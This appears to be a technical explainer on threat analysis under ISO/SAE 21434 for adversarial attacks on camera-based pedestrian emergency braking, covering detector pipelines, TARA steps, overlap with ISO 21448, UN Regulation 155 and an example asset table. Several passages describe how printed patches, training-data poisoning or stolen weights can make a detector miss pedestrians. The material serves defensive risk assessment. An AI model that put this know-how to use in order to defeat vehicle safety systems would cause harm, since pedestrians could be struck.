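# Threat modelling for adversarial attacks on camera-based pedestrian detection in emergency braking under ISO/SAE 21434

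## Emergency braking, adversarial attacks and the ISO/SAE 21434 risk analysis

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a vehicle's brakes when it predicts a collision and the driver has not reacted. Pedestrian AEB does this when the predicted collision is with a person on foot. In many cars, it relies on a forward-facing camera, with or without radar, and a neural network that detects people in the camera's images. The network makes some mistakes on its own, and people can also cause mistakes deliberately, for instance by wearing a printed pattern that keeps the network from detecting the wearer.

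Car makers and their suppliers have to decide which of these adversarial attacks deserve money and engineering time. ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), contains a procedure for that decision called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, published the standard jointly.

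### From image to brake

The camera usually sits behind the windscreen and captures tens of images, or frames, per second. Each frame is a grid of numbers, typically three per pixel for colour. The detector, a neural network, passes this grid through many layers of arithmetic. Early layers respond to simple features such as edges, and later layers respond to larger patterns that tend to occur with a head, a torso or a pair of legs.

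The last layers then output candidates for many positions in the frame. Each candidate consists of four numbers that define a rectangle, called the bounding box, and a score between 0 and 1, called the confidence, for each class of object in the training data. A pedestrian confidence of 0.9 means that nine out of ten such boxes contain a pedestrian only if the engineers have calibrated the detector that way.

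Most candidates are useless, so software drops those whose confidence lies below a threshold and, in most designs, keeps only the highest-scoring box where several overlap on one person. This leaves a short list of entries such as "pedestrian, this box, 0.87". Lowering the threshold means fewer missed pedestrians but more false detections.

Emergency braking normally requires more than one box in one frame. Tracking software links boxes from successive frames into the path of one person, estimates how far away that person is, and predicts whether the path will cross the car's. Time to collision, a common measure, is distance divided by closing speed. At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres each second, so a pedestrian standing 25 metres ahead in its lane is 1.8 seconds away. When this time falls below a set limit and the driver has neither braked nor steered, the function warns the driver, brakes,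 or does both in sequence. Designers keep the limit short because braking hard when no pedestrian is there is dangerous if another car is following closely.

### What an adversarial attack does to a detector

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to what a neural network receives or learns, intended to make it give a wrong output. Networks are vulnerable to such attacks because of how they are trained. Engineers show the network a very large number of labelled images, and an algorithm adjusts its internal weights until the outputs mostly match the labels. This process does not force the network to rely on the cues a human would use, so it can become very sensitive to details that no human would notice or care about.

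An attacker can use the same method as training, but keep the weights fixed and search for a change to the image. To hide a pedestrian in an image *x*, the attacker looks for an allowed change *d* such that *s*(*x* + *d*) < *t*, where *s*(*x*) is the confidence that a given box holds a pedestrian and *t* is the detection threshold.

Which changes are "allowed" depends on the attacker's access. Someone with access to the image data inside the car could alter every pixel slightly, while someone on the pavement controls only a surface, such as a jacket or a poster, and cannot choose the exact distance, angle or light in which the camera will capture it. An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern that an attacker has computed for this second situation. The words "or learns" in the definition cover tampering with the training data or the finished model.

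Attackers also differ in what they know about the targeted model. White-box attackers have access to its internals, including its weights. Black-box attackers must work from the model's outputs or prepare the attack on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. A production car's detector is normally a trade secret, so this difference affects how hard an attack is in practice.

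Three effects matter for pedestrian AEB. In a missed detection, the detector does not report a real pedestrian in the frame because the attack has pushed the confidence below the threshold. In false braking, the AEB brakes for a pedestrian who is not there. To cause this, the attack has to raise the confidence for an empty patch of road, or for a picture of a person, above the threshold for long enough to produce a track. The third effect is delay, in which the detector reports the pedestrian late or with a box so badly placed that the distance estimate is too long.

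An attack that only delays detection can still cause a collision. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h brakes at 8 metres per second squared. It needs about 12 metres to stop, so it just avoids the pedestrian if it starts braking 12 metres away. If an attack hides the pedestrian for 0.3 seconds (nine frames at 30 frames per second) when braking should begin, and the tracking software does not compensate for the missed detections, the car travels another 4.2 metres at 50 km/h before braking and hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h.

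The example also shows why the attack success rate, the figure researchers usually report, needs careful interpretation. It is the share of trials in which the attack achieves its stated effect, usually counted per image. Nine hidden frames are a low success rate over an approach of several seconds. Conversely, an attack that hides the pedestrian in half of all frames, scattered at random, may not affect the braking if the tracker copes with short gaps. A risk analysis is ultimately about system-level effects, such as a change in what the vehicle does.

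### The seven activities

A TARA starts from an item, which ISO/SAE define as a component or set of components that implements a function at the vehicle level. They give braking as an example of such a function. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023) explain in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* that engineers write down the item's boundary, its functions, a preliminary architecture and their assumptions about security before the analysis begins.

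Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, list seven risk analysis activities. Abouelnaga and Jakobs count six because they stop at the risk value and omit the decision on how to treat the risk. The seven activities are as follows.

1. *Asset identification.* The analysts list the objects whose compromise can lead to harm, the property at stake in each (integrity, availability or confidentiality), and the resulting damage scenario, meaning an adverse consequence for a road user. In pedestrian braking, the image stream is an asset, since a car that acts on falsified images may run into someone on a crossing.

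2. *Threat scenario identification.* They state what could compromise that property and so bring the damage about. For example, someone manipulates the scene in front of the camera so that the detector does not report a pedestrian who is there.

3. *Impact rating.* They rate each damage scenario for its safety, financial, operational and privacy consequences, on four levels from negligible to severe. A car that hits a pedestrian without braking can kill, which puts the safety rating at or near the top of the scale.

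4. *Attack path analysis.* They work out the deliberate actions that would realise the threat scenario, either downwards from the attacker's goal with an attack tree or upwards from known weaknesses. One path to a missed pedestrian is to prepare a patch on a substitute detector, print it on clothing and have someone wear it where the car will pass.

5. *Attack feasibility rating.* They rate how easily someone could carry out each path: very low, low, medium or high. A path through printed clothing needs no access to the car's electronics, while a path through the camera's firmware does, and the two may well get different ratings.

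6. *Risk value determination.* They combine impact and feasibility into a whole number from 1 (lowest) to 5. The unbraked collision gets a higher number if an easy path leads to it than if only a very laborious one does.

7. *Risk treatment decision.* The manufacturer avoids, reduces, shares or retains the risk. It could reduce the risk of missed pedestrians by adding a second kind of sensor, or retain it and put its reasons on record.

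Several points in these definitions are easy to pass over. ISO/SAE name the pedestrian among their examples of a road user, next to the passenger and the motorist. Harm to people outside the car therefore counts in full, even though the attacked component belongs to somebody else. An attack path consists of deliberate actions, so a jacket whose pattern happens to confuse the detector is no attack, however bad the result. (A separate standard, ISO 21448 on the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, deals with hazards from performance limits where nothing is broken.)

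The definition of risk also has only two components, impact and attack feasibility. Feasibility measures how easy an attack is to carry out, without estimating how many people would want to fool a stranger's car into hitting a pedestrian or how often they would try. An attack can therefore have a "high" feasibility rating even if nobody has ever attempted it on a public road. This makes "likelihood" a misleading term for feasibility, although Abouelnaga and Jakobs use it here and readers used to insurance or accident statistics will be tempted to do the same.

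A first analysis roughly follows the seven steps in order, but the standard does not limit engineers to a single pass. Clause 15, which holds the TARA, describes modular methods that other clauses call on. Clause 9, for example, uses them at the concept stage, when engineers derive cybersecurity goals for the item. Engineers can use the methods at any point in the life of an item or component (SAE Update, 2021). If a researcher demonstrates an easier way to make an adversarial patch three years after the car goes on sale, the manufacturer can update the feasibility rating and the results that depend on it without rating the harm of a collision again.

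The standard example of these steps in the automotive literature is an attack on the vehicle's network rather than a printed jacket. Abouelnaga and Jakobs take the data traffic for the brakes as their asset. In their threat scenario, an attacker who has got into the network forges messages to the brake control unit on the CAN bus, which connects the car's control units. The car brakes fully without cause and collides with another vehicle at high speed. With an adversarial patch, every message on the network is genuine and goes from the right unit to the right recipient, but its content is wrong. The seven activities can cover both cases, but message authentication, the usual remedy for the first, does not prevent the second.

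### Required activities, open methods

The standard requires users to carry out the analysis but leaves them much freedom in how they do it. Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe this as "WHAT, not HOW". The standard names the rating levels without saying exactly what each level means or how to map a real case onto it. Its scope statement likewise says that it prescribes no specific technology or solution.

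Published accounts differ slightly on how to rate attack feasibility. Abouelnaga and Jakobs write that analysts "should" use one of three approaches, based on attack potential (the effort an attack demands), the exploitability part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), or the attack vector alone. Breier and Hou describe these approaches as examples from an annex and write that the standard prescribes none of them. Both accounts can be right, because ISO/SAE distinguish requirements from recommendations and permissions, and "should" ordinarily signals a recommendation.

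The choice of approach can change the feasibility rating. Breier and Hou applied all three approaches to attacks that require physical access to a control unit. The CVSS and attack-vector approaches returned "very low" every time, however well or badly the unit resisted attack. The attack-potential approach could give the same path any of the four ratings, depending on how much attackers already knew and on who the attacker was. These paths involve opening up hardware, so the result does not transfer directly to a pattern on a jacket, where the attacker never touches the car. For both kinds of attack, though, a feasibility rating means little to a reader who does not know which method produced it. Two teams could analyse the same patch against the same car and arrive at different risk values without either having made a mistake.

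### Editions and status

SAE J3061, a cybersecurity guidebook for vehicle systems, preceded ISO/SAE 21434. A timeline by the security consultancy NCC Group (2025) dates the guidebook to January 2016. Work on the joint standard began the same year. According to Mobility Engineering's *SAE and ISO Publish Joint Automotive Cybersecurity Standard*, a draft followed in February 2020, and the joint group had more than 100 experts from 14 nations. The first edition appeared in August 2021 and replaced J3061. Its foreword describes the change as a complete rework of contents and structure.

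That first edition is still current. ISO's catalogue page for *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) showed no later edition in June 2026, and it states that the standard is not in itself legally mandatory. In August 2026, the British Standards Institution's entry, *Road vehicles. Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), was marked "Current, Under Review".

A second edition of ISO/SAE 21434 is planned. Krzeszewski (2025), co-convener of the joint working group, described the plan in December 2025 in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*. The group had collected comments on the first edition in 2024 and settled the main questions of scope in November 2025. It expected development to start in 2026 and take at least three years, which would put publication in 2029 at the earliest. Neither catalogue page mentions a draft, so it is unclear whether the writing has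 begun. According to Krzeszewski, the scope and structure will stay the same. The planned additions include guidance on conducting a TARA from different positions, such as a supplier's, and at least two worked examples, so that no single one looks like a blueprint. The guidance would be useful to a camera supplier who has to analyse a detector without knowing the car around it.

Two companion documents delayed the revision. One is ISO/SAE TR 8477, a technical report on verification and validation, which BSI lists as published in 2026 and which the working group intends to merge into the second edition. The other, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, covers two concepts, which *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2025) explains. Cybersecurity assurance levels set how rigorously engineers carry out security work on a given goal. Targeted attack feasibility states how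 hard an attack is supposed to be once the controls are in place, so that a car maker can tell a supplier how strong the controls must be. Wooderson gave the first quarter of 2026 as the expected publication date, but the German standards body DIN's listing, *Road vehicles* (2026), shows a draft dated July 2026, and in October Breier and Hou still described the document as under publication.

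## Deciding whether an attack on what the camera sees is a cybersecurity matter

Someone who wears a patterned shirt to hide from a car's pedestrian detector does not break into a computer. The camera records the shirt correctly, and the software runs as its developers wrote it. That looks less like hacking than like a performance limit covered by ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard. The manufacturer has to decide first which analysis the shirt belongs in, because otherwise the security and safety teams may each leave it to the other.

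### The case for ISO/SAE 21434

ISO/SAE 21434 covers the electrical and electronic systems of production vehicles, "including their components and interfaces". The camera is a component of such a system, and it is natural to count the lens as an interface, since all the camera's information about pedestrians arrives through it. The definitions do not require a break-in, so printing a pattern, wearing it and walking onto a crossing is enough to make up an attack path.

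An attack has to compromise some property of an asset. Here it compromises the integrity of the detector's list of objects, which now omits a pedestrian. The image of the shirt is accurate, so its integrity seems intact, and analysts who list only the camera data as an asset may well conclude, wrongly, that there is nothing to analyse.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), supports the same conclusion because its scope excludes both cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. If ISO/SAE 21434 did not cover a person who wears the shirt on purpose, it is hard to see which standard would.

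In Europe, at least, usage favours treating an attack on what the camera sees as a cybersecurity matter. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists adversarial machine learning among the vulnerabilities of AI for autonomous driving, in a chapter on cybersecurity. The introduction to ISO 21448 assigns any "attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities" to ISO/SAE 21434 (ISO, 2022), but one can argue that an easily fooled detector is merely a poor detector, not a security vulnerability.

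### The case for ISO 21448

ISO 21448 is meant to prevent unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", which include both gaps in the specification and limits in performance. ISO lists emergency intervention systems among the functions to which the standard especially applies. The standard's examples of causes include a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input, which it describes as particularly relevant to machine learning. The table that lists attacks under ISO/SAE 21434 lists the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms under ISO 21448.

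The shirt fits the standard's model of cause and effect, whatever the wearer's motive. The pattern is a *triggering condition*, a specific condition in a scene that sets off a hazard. It activates an insufficiency in the detector, which is its sensitivity to such patterns. This leads to an *output insufficiency* (no bounding box) and then to hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level (no braking).

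There is also the practical argument that the people who can fix the weakness are mostly perception engineers, who can add training data, change the sensor requirements or restrict the function.

The SOTIF analysis lacks a good way to judge how much a deliberate trigger matters. ISO's first example of an acceptance criterion is a tolerable rate of one accident per so many kilometres, which engineers derive from traffic statistics. This makes sense for fog, low sun and dark coats. But a pattern computed to defeat a detector will practically never appear by chance, so engineers who judge it by its frequency in ordinary traffic could correctly dismiss it under that criterion. The attacker chooses when and where the pattern appears, and data on past traffic are of very little use in predicting that. This is the strongest reason not to leave the shirt to the SOTIF team alone.

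### What ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 add

ISO 26262, the older standard on functional safety, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics, whether from random hardware failures (a memory cell that flips) or systematic ones (a programming error). ISO explains that the standard assumes the intended function is safe and addresses deviations from it. A detector that misses a pedestrian in a patterned shirt is still working as designed, so ISO 26262 does not cover the weakness itself.

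ISO 26262 supplies the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), in which engineers identify what could go wrong at the level of the whole vehicle and set safety goals. "The car does not brake for a pedestrian" is the same hazard whether the cause is a broken cable or a shirt with an adversarial pattern. ISO/SAE 21434 has only one normative reference, meaning an outside document that users need in order to apply the standard. That reference is the part of ISO 26262 on the concept phase, which contains the HARA.

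The newest of these documents is ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full standard. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), it addresses undesired safety-related behaviour caused by output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements, such as the trained model. It also describes properties of AI systems, including robustness, on which engineers can build a safety argument. Its scope does not mention attackers, and it concentrates on machine learning without detailing any specific method, including deep neural networks. For pedestrian AEB, it helps make the argument about the detector more specific than ISO 21448 does, but it does not settle who analyses the shirt. ISO lists both documents as due for revision, so the boundaries may move.

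### Reflective clothing as an accidental attack

Clothing can stop a production car from braking for a pedestrian even when nobody intends it to. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, tested this on a track. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin crossing at a crosswalk in the dark. The mannequin wore black clothing, black with a reflective jacket, black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, or white. Lighting at the crosswalk was 0, 10 or 20 lux, and the US Federal Highway Administration recommends 20 lux.

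The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of 167 trials. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of its trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average speed reduction for each combination. The results below are for low beams and 20 lux.

| Car | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
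|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Strips that make a person easier for human drivers to recognise raised the Mazda's average impact speed from about 6 km/h to 40 km/h, a result an attacker would want. The strips had no effect on the Honda at 0 lux, but only because with low beams it did not brake for black clothing at that light level either.

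The tests do not show why this happened. Kidd and Spivey measured how the cars behaved, not what their detectors output, so the network may have missed the mannequin or later software may have discarded a correct detection. They suggest that the strips may have made the body look like separate segments. Two of the three systems also had radar, but Kidd and Spivey do not say which two. They ran at most three trials per condition and no significance tests. They also put the strips on black clothing, while road workers usually wear them on bright orange or yellow. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often road workers are at risk, but good evidence that clothing alone can decide whether a production car brakes.

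They also show that a car can earn a good rating and still have this kind of weakness. IIHS had rated the CR-V "advanced" in its standard night test, in which the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that fixed requirements for test mannequins may encourage narrow designs.

### One weakness, two analyses

For the reflective strips, the SOTIF team asks how many people wear them near traffic at night, under what lighting, and how often the car would then fail to brake. The security team asks how easily somebody could use the same strips to cause a collision on purpose, for example by giving them to a person who does not know their effect. Both teams are assessing the same weakness and the same possible death, but their answers can differ widely. Because strips are common, they may rank high in the SOTIF analysis even if no one ever misuses them. A computed patch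 may rank high only in the security analysis.

The remedies also differ. Adding many pictures of people in reflective strips to the training data could solve the road workers' problem, but it might do very little against an attacker, who can look for another pattern that the retrained detector still misses. A second sensor that does not depend on visible patterns would probably help with both, provided the braking software lets it override the camera.

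Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, propose a six-step workflow that combines safety and security analysis. They claim that neither analysis alone fully covers the failures caused by the limitations of neural networks in automated driving, and that nobody had systematically studied the resulting risks. The workflow covers five limitations: lack of generalisation, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness. Others had already applied threat analysis to driving perception, including attacks on traffic signs, so what is new is the combined analysis and the wider range of limitations.

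| Step | Safety side (HARA) | Security side (TARA) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Define the item, shared by both sides | Define the item, shared by both sides |
| 2 | Examine its functions and how each limitation could degrade them | Identify assets and security goals |
| 3 | Identify hazards | Identify threat scenarios |
| 4–5 | Rate severity, exposure and controllability, and derive a safety integrity level | Rate impact and feasibility, and derive a risk level |
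| 6 | Set safety goals | Decide how to treat each risk |

The paper names six assets and analyses three: the integrity of sensor data, the behaviour of the network, and the perception outputs. It excludes the runtime environment, the configuration and calibration data, and the model update and training pipeline on the grounds that the network's limitations do not directly affect them. Excluding the training pipeline seems inconsistent with one of the paper's own threat scenarios, in which an attacker slips manipulated images into the training data.

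The shared first step is the most useful part for pedestrian AEB. If the security team's item ends at the camera's connector and the safety team's includes the scene in front of the camera, they will disagree about the shirt without realising why. The rest applies less well because the paper assumes a car at SAE level 3 or above, which drives itself at least part of the time, while AEB assists a driver who may still brake. The authors also say that the ratings are their own judgement.

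Using HARA for the safety side is also a problem. Pavlitska and colleagues chose it because the main standards mandate it and set out its structure. But HARA comes from ISO 26262, and ISO assigns performance limits to ISO 21448, which has its own clauses for evaluating them. Their safety table includes misclassification from crafted adversarial inputs. To rate it, the analyst has to estimate exposure, meaning how often the situation occurs, and for a deliberate act that estimate has the same flaw as the accident rate per kilometre. A manufacturer would do better to keep the shared item and the paired steps, but use the ISO 21448 evaluation on the safety side.

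### What UN Regulation 155 requires

The choice of analysis also has legal consequences. *UN Regulation No. 155* (United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, 2025) sets the cybersecurity conditions for approving a vehicle type in the countries that apply it. The manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, considering every threat in Part A of Annex 5 "as well as any other relevant risk". It must implement proportionate mitigations, test them before approval and keep the assessment current. The approval authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not done the assessment.

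Annex 5 does not mention cameras, adversarial patterns or machine learning, but two entries come close. One of them, entry 16.3, is "interference with short range wireless systems or sensors", which could mean any sensor or only wireless ones. It is listed under external connectivity, and its mitigation is security controls for systems with remote access, which suggests that it covers only wireless sensors.

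Entry 32.1 fits better. It includes manipulation of the information that a sensor collects, and its example is a magnet used to tamper with a sensor on the gearbox. Like the camera looking at the shirt, that sensor works properly and measures what is there, and nobody has altered any code. However, the attacker needs physical access to the car, and the annex lists the entry under physical manipulation of systems. The listed mitigation, preventing and detecting unauthorised access, does not help against a pedestrian's clothing. Comparing data from different sources, which the annex lists among its measures against falsified vehicle data, is more suitable.

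So the list covers manipulated sensor input in general terms but does not clearly cover a manipulated scene. The manufacturer's duty still extends to relevant risks outside the list, and where a listed mitigation is irrelevant or insufficient, UNECE requires another appropriate one. If a manufacturer argued that a shirt is not a "cyber threat", an approval authority would have good grounds to reject the argument. The regulation does not define that term, but it defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness of an asset that a threat can exploit.

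### A decision rule and two handovers

None of these documents contains a rule for dividing the work, but their scopes suggest that analysts should identify what could cause the wrong output and record the weakness in every analysis whose scope covers one of those causes.

- Could a part or program deviate from its specification? If so, it belongs in the ISO 26262 analysis.
- Could ordinary traffic, weather or clothing cause it, with nobody intending it? If so, it belongs in the ISO 21448 analysis, with ISO/PAS 8800 for the trained model.
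- Could someone cause it on purpose, by making the item misjudge the scene? If so, it belongs in the TARA, whether or not that person gains access to the electronics.

Under this rule, mud on the windscreen is a SOTIF matter, while paint that someone has sprayed over the camera's view belongs in the TARA. An advertisement showing a life-size person goes to the SOTIF team if it makes cars brake, and also to the security team, since someone could put up such a picture to make them brake. A prankster who steps into the road to make a car stop belongs in none of the three, because the detector has reported a real pedestrian and the car has braked as it should.

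The SOTIF team has to give the security team its list of known triggering conditions, with the measured effect on braking and the circumstances in which it occurs. An attacker could use this list to find weaknesses, so access to it needs to be limited. The security team has to tell the SOTIF team about any attack that works with everyday objects, or with such a wide range of patterns that one could occur by chance. It also has to share its planned controls, because they can affect detection. For example, a filter that removes suspicious patterns from the image may also remove part of a striped coat, so the SOTIF team has to repeat its tests with the filter on.

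Neither team should close an entry by pointing to the other's standard until the other team has accepted the entry in writing. The same rule applies to reports from the road. When a car has failed to brake for a pedestrian and nobody knows why, both teams need the report, because the first account of such a collision will rarely show whether anyone intended it.

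## Describing the system from lens to brake and listing what needs protection

The item definition comes first, and mistakes in it carry through the whole TARA. If it leaves out an asset, nobody will write a damage scenario for that asset, look for attack paths to it or rate those paths.

### An example item

This example uses an invented car with one forward-facing camera that delivers 30 frames per second. Variant A relies on the camera alone, and variant B adds a forward radar. The item definition could read as follows.

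- *Function.* The item warns the driver and brakes when it predicts a collision with a pedestrian, at speeds from 10 to 73 km/h.
- *Boundary.* The item begins at the outer surface of the windscreen in front of the camera and ends where the brake controller accepts a brake request. Variant B also includes the radar. The brake hydraulics lie outside and have their own analysis.
- *Architecture.* The camera sends images over a cable to a driver-assistance computer, which runs the detector, the tracker and the decision logic. In variant B, the radar sends its measurements to the same computer over a CAN bus. The computer sends brake requests to the brake controller over a second CAN bus and receives the car's speed from it.
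- *Surroundings.* The car drives on public roads, by day and by night, among people whom the manufacturer does not know.
- *Assumptions.* A supplier trains the detector, and the manufacturer can replace it through a software update. The driver does not brake.

The assumptions need the most care. In *Secure by Design Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems in Accordance with ISO 21434*, Berdich and Groza assume that signed updates and tamper-resistant hardware already protect the firmware and the components, so they list only CAN messages as assets. They do this to save space, which is reasonable in a book chapter, but in a real analysis the same assumption would also remove the detector's weights from the asset list, because the car stores them alongside its other software. It is better to record existing protection as part of the architecture and use it to lower the feasibility rating of the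 attack paths it obstructs.

Both variants have counterparts on the market. In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) name Tesla Autopilot and Subaru EyeSight as systems that follow the vehicle ahead by camera alone, and Apollo and OpenPilot as systems that combine camera and radar. They say most emergency braking systems use both sensors.

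Variant B may not be better in every respect. The 2023 Forester did by far the best in the IIHS night tests, and if its EyeSight system also brakes for pedestrians by camera alone, it was the only one of the three cars without radar.

### From the lens to the object list

Light from the scene passes through the windscreen and the lens, which focuses it on the image sensor. Each point on the sensor collects light for a short exposure time and turns it into a number. Many sensors read out their rows one after another, so the top and bottom of a frame show slightly different moments.

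The image processor turns these raw numbers into a usable picture. It reduces noise and fills in the missing colours, because each point on the sensor normally measures only one. It also compresses the range of brightness so that a dark pavement and a bright headlamp both fit into the available values.

The processor also measures the brightness of each frame and uses it to set the sensor's exposure for the next one. A strong lamp in one corner of the picture can therefore darken a pedestrian in another corner one frame later. Block diagrams often omit this feedback path from the processor to the sensor.

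The data sent over the camera's link depends on where the detector runs. In *Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment (TARA) Analysis of an Autonomous Emergency Braking* (Della Monica, Munjal and colleagues, 2025), the camera sends its data over Ethernet to a unit that combines it with radar data. In Berdich and Groza's architecture, a camera and radar unit calculates an obstacle's distance and relative speed itself and sends only those results over a private CAN bus.

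An attacker on a link that carries images has to alter them so that a neural network misjudges them, whereas an attacker on a link that carries distances only has to alter a distance and needs no knowledge of neural networks. The example car sends images, so its image link is a separate asset.

In the driver-assistance computer, the detector turns each frame into boxes with confidences, and the tracker joins them into paths. The tracker also needs a distance. With a single camera, a common method is to use the point where the pedestrian's feet meet the road. On a flat road, the distance is

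*Z* = *h* / tan *θ*,

where *h* is the height of the camera and *θ* is the angle between the horizon and the feet. For a camera 1.3 metres above the road and a pedestrian 25 metres from it, *θ* is about 3.0 degrees. If the system measures half a degree too little, it puts the pedestrian at 30 metres. At 60 km/h, the car covers those five metres in 0.3 seconds.

So the lower edge of the bounding box can matter as much as the confidence, and the stored mounting angle of the camera needs protection too. (Some designs train the network to estimate distance directly, and then the weights carry this risk.)

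### From the object list to the brakes

Variant B also has a radar, which measures distance and relative speed from radio reflections. Fusion software combines these measurements with the camera's, and Zhou and colleagues write that it usually uses a Kalman filter. The filter predicts where an object will be next and corrects the prediction with each new measurement, giving more weight to the sensor that the designers consider more accurate.

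Whether both sensors must report a pedestrian before the car brakes is a design decision separate from the filter. If both must agree, a picture of a person is unlikely to cause false braking on its own, but hiding a real person from the camera is enough to prevent braking. If the radar alone can trigger braking, hiding from the camera achieves less, but any radar error can stop the car. The example leaves this rule open, so the assumed rule has to be given with every later rating for variant B. Tests are needed to determine how much tracking and fusion weaken a particular attack.

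The decision logic then compares the time to collision with its thresholds. In the data flow of Della Monica and colleagues, it first uses the car's rate of turn to decide whether the road is straight or curved, then chooses between a warning, partial braking and full braking. Berdich and Groza describe a warning followed by three stages of braking. In their architecture, the driver-assistance unit sends the requested deceleration over the chassis CAN bus to the electronic stability control (ESC) unit, which acts as the brake controller. The ESC also reports the car's speed to the driver-assistance unit, so a false speed can distort the next decision.

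An analyst can check any such diagram by tracing an unbroken path from the incoming light to the brakes. The component descriptions by Della Monica and colleagues name eleven links, including those to the brake lamp and from the airbag unit, but none carries a brake request from the fusion unit to the ESC. An analyst working from these descriptions alone would have no place to record a forged brake request, which is probably the most direct attack on the system.

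### Trust boundaries, including the optical one

A trust boundary is a point in the data flow where a component receives input that a less trusted party may have influenced. Security engineers mark these boundaries to show where components need to check their input.

The first boundary in the example car is the windscreen. Anyone in the camera's view can change the light that crosses it by wearing, carrying or putting up something.

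The boundary where light enters the camera is easy to overlook when an analysis concentrates on electronic links, as two published analyses do. Della Monica and colleagues list one connection for the camera, its output to the fusion unit, and no input. Berdich and Groza assign their six possible attackers to signals such as distance, speed and deceleration. They mention manipulation of what the sensors pick up only as an additional path to two of their ten damage scenarios.

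The optical boundary also differs from the others because its input cannot be authenticated. Light has no sender to verify, and a camera cannot reject it. The system can only check whether the image is plausible, for instance by comparing it with earlier frames or with data from another sensor.

The radar antenna in variant B is a similar boundary for radio waves. Further in, the example car has two electronic boundaries. One is the cable between the camera and the computer, where an attacker needs physical access or control of a device at either end. The other is the CAN bus to the brake controller, which other control units may share. Cryptographic authentication can help protect both, provided the devices at both ends have not been compromised.

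Two more boundaries concern how the detector gets into the car. The car accepts new software and weights from the manufacturer's update servers, and Zhou and colleagues name the update mechanism as one way to plant malware that alters live camera images. Before that, the supplier takes in training images and labels, perhaps from contractors or public collections. This last boundary is far from the vehicle, so a vehicle diagram won't show it unless someone adds it.

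Della Monica and colleagues draw a trusted boundary around a cluster of components and treat the data inside as protected against tampering. Analysts should ask for evidence that the design provides this protection before they exclude attacks from within the cluster.

### The asset table

The assets follow fairly directly from the data flow and the boundaries. Zhou and colleagues distinguish three points where an attacker can intervene in a driver-assistance system, namely the neural network's input, its output and the control commands. These correspond to the image stream, the object list and the brake request in the table. The other rows cover what these three depend on.

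| Asset | Property at stake | What can follow from its loss |
|---|---|---|
| Image stream, from sensor to detector | Integrity | The detector works on a falsified scene and misses, invents or misplaces a pedestrian |
| | Availability | The detector has no current picture |
| Model weights | Integrity | The detector makes errors that an attacker has chosen, possibly in every car with that software |
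| | Confidentiality | Attackers can prepare white-box attacks |
| Training data and labels | Integrity | The supplier trains a detector with a hidden weakness |
| Camera calibration and detection threshold | Integrity | Distances are wrong, or the detector discards real pedestrians |
| Object list, including distances | Integrity | The car does not brake, brakes late or brakes for nobody |
| | Availability | The decision logic has nothing to act on |
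| Radar measurements (variant B) | Integrity, availability | Fusion confirms a false object or rejects a real one |
| Vehicle speed | Integrity | The time to collision is wrong |
| Brake request | Integrity | The car brakes without cause or does not brake |
| | Availability | A correct decision never reaches the brakes |

An adversarial patch on a jacket belongs in the row for the object list, while the row for the image stream covers frames that someone alters inside the car. The team therefore has to define integrity for the object list as agreement with the scene. Under the usual definition for a message, "unchanged since the detector produced it", the analysis would leave out the patch.

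Confidentiality should be assessed separately for each asset. Berdich and Groza reasonably set it aside for CAN messages, since an attacker gains little from reading a distance that anyone at the roadside can estimate. It matters more for the detector's weights. Disclosing them harms nobody directly, but an attacker with a copy can test adversarial patterns against it for as long as they like without going near a car.

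A loss of availability is often easier to handle than a loss of integrity, because the car can detect that data have stopped arriving and warn the driver. If the object list arrives on time and in the right format but omits a pedestrian, there is no obvious sign of a fault. The team should therefore list the two properties in separate rows.

It also makes sense to separate distance from speed within the object list. When Berdich and Groza replaced some of the relative-distance values in a simulation with random ones, the car hit the pedestrian at every replacement rate they tried, but replacing relative-speed values in the same way caused no collision. That result comes from one simulated scenario and one control design, so a different car could well show the opposite.

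### How much time the car has

The item definition should also state the timing, because it determines how long an attack has to work. Suppose the example car brakes at 9 metres per second squared and needs 0.3 seconds between the last frame on which it bases its decision and full braking. Its stopping distance is then

*d* = *vτ* + *v*² / (2*a*),

where *v* is the speed, *τ* the delay and *a* the deceleration. From 40 km/h (11.1 metres per second), the car covers 3.3 metres during the delay and 6.9 metres while braking, about 10.2 metres in total. From 60 km/h, the figures are 5.0 and 15.4 metres, about 20.4 in total.

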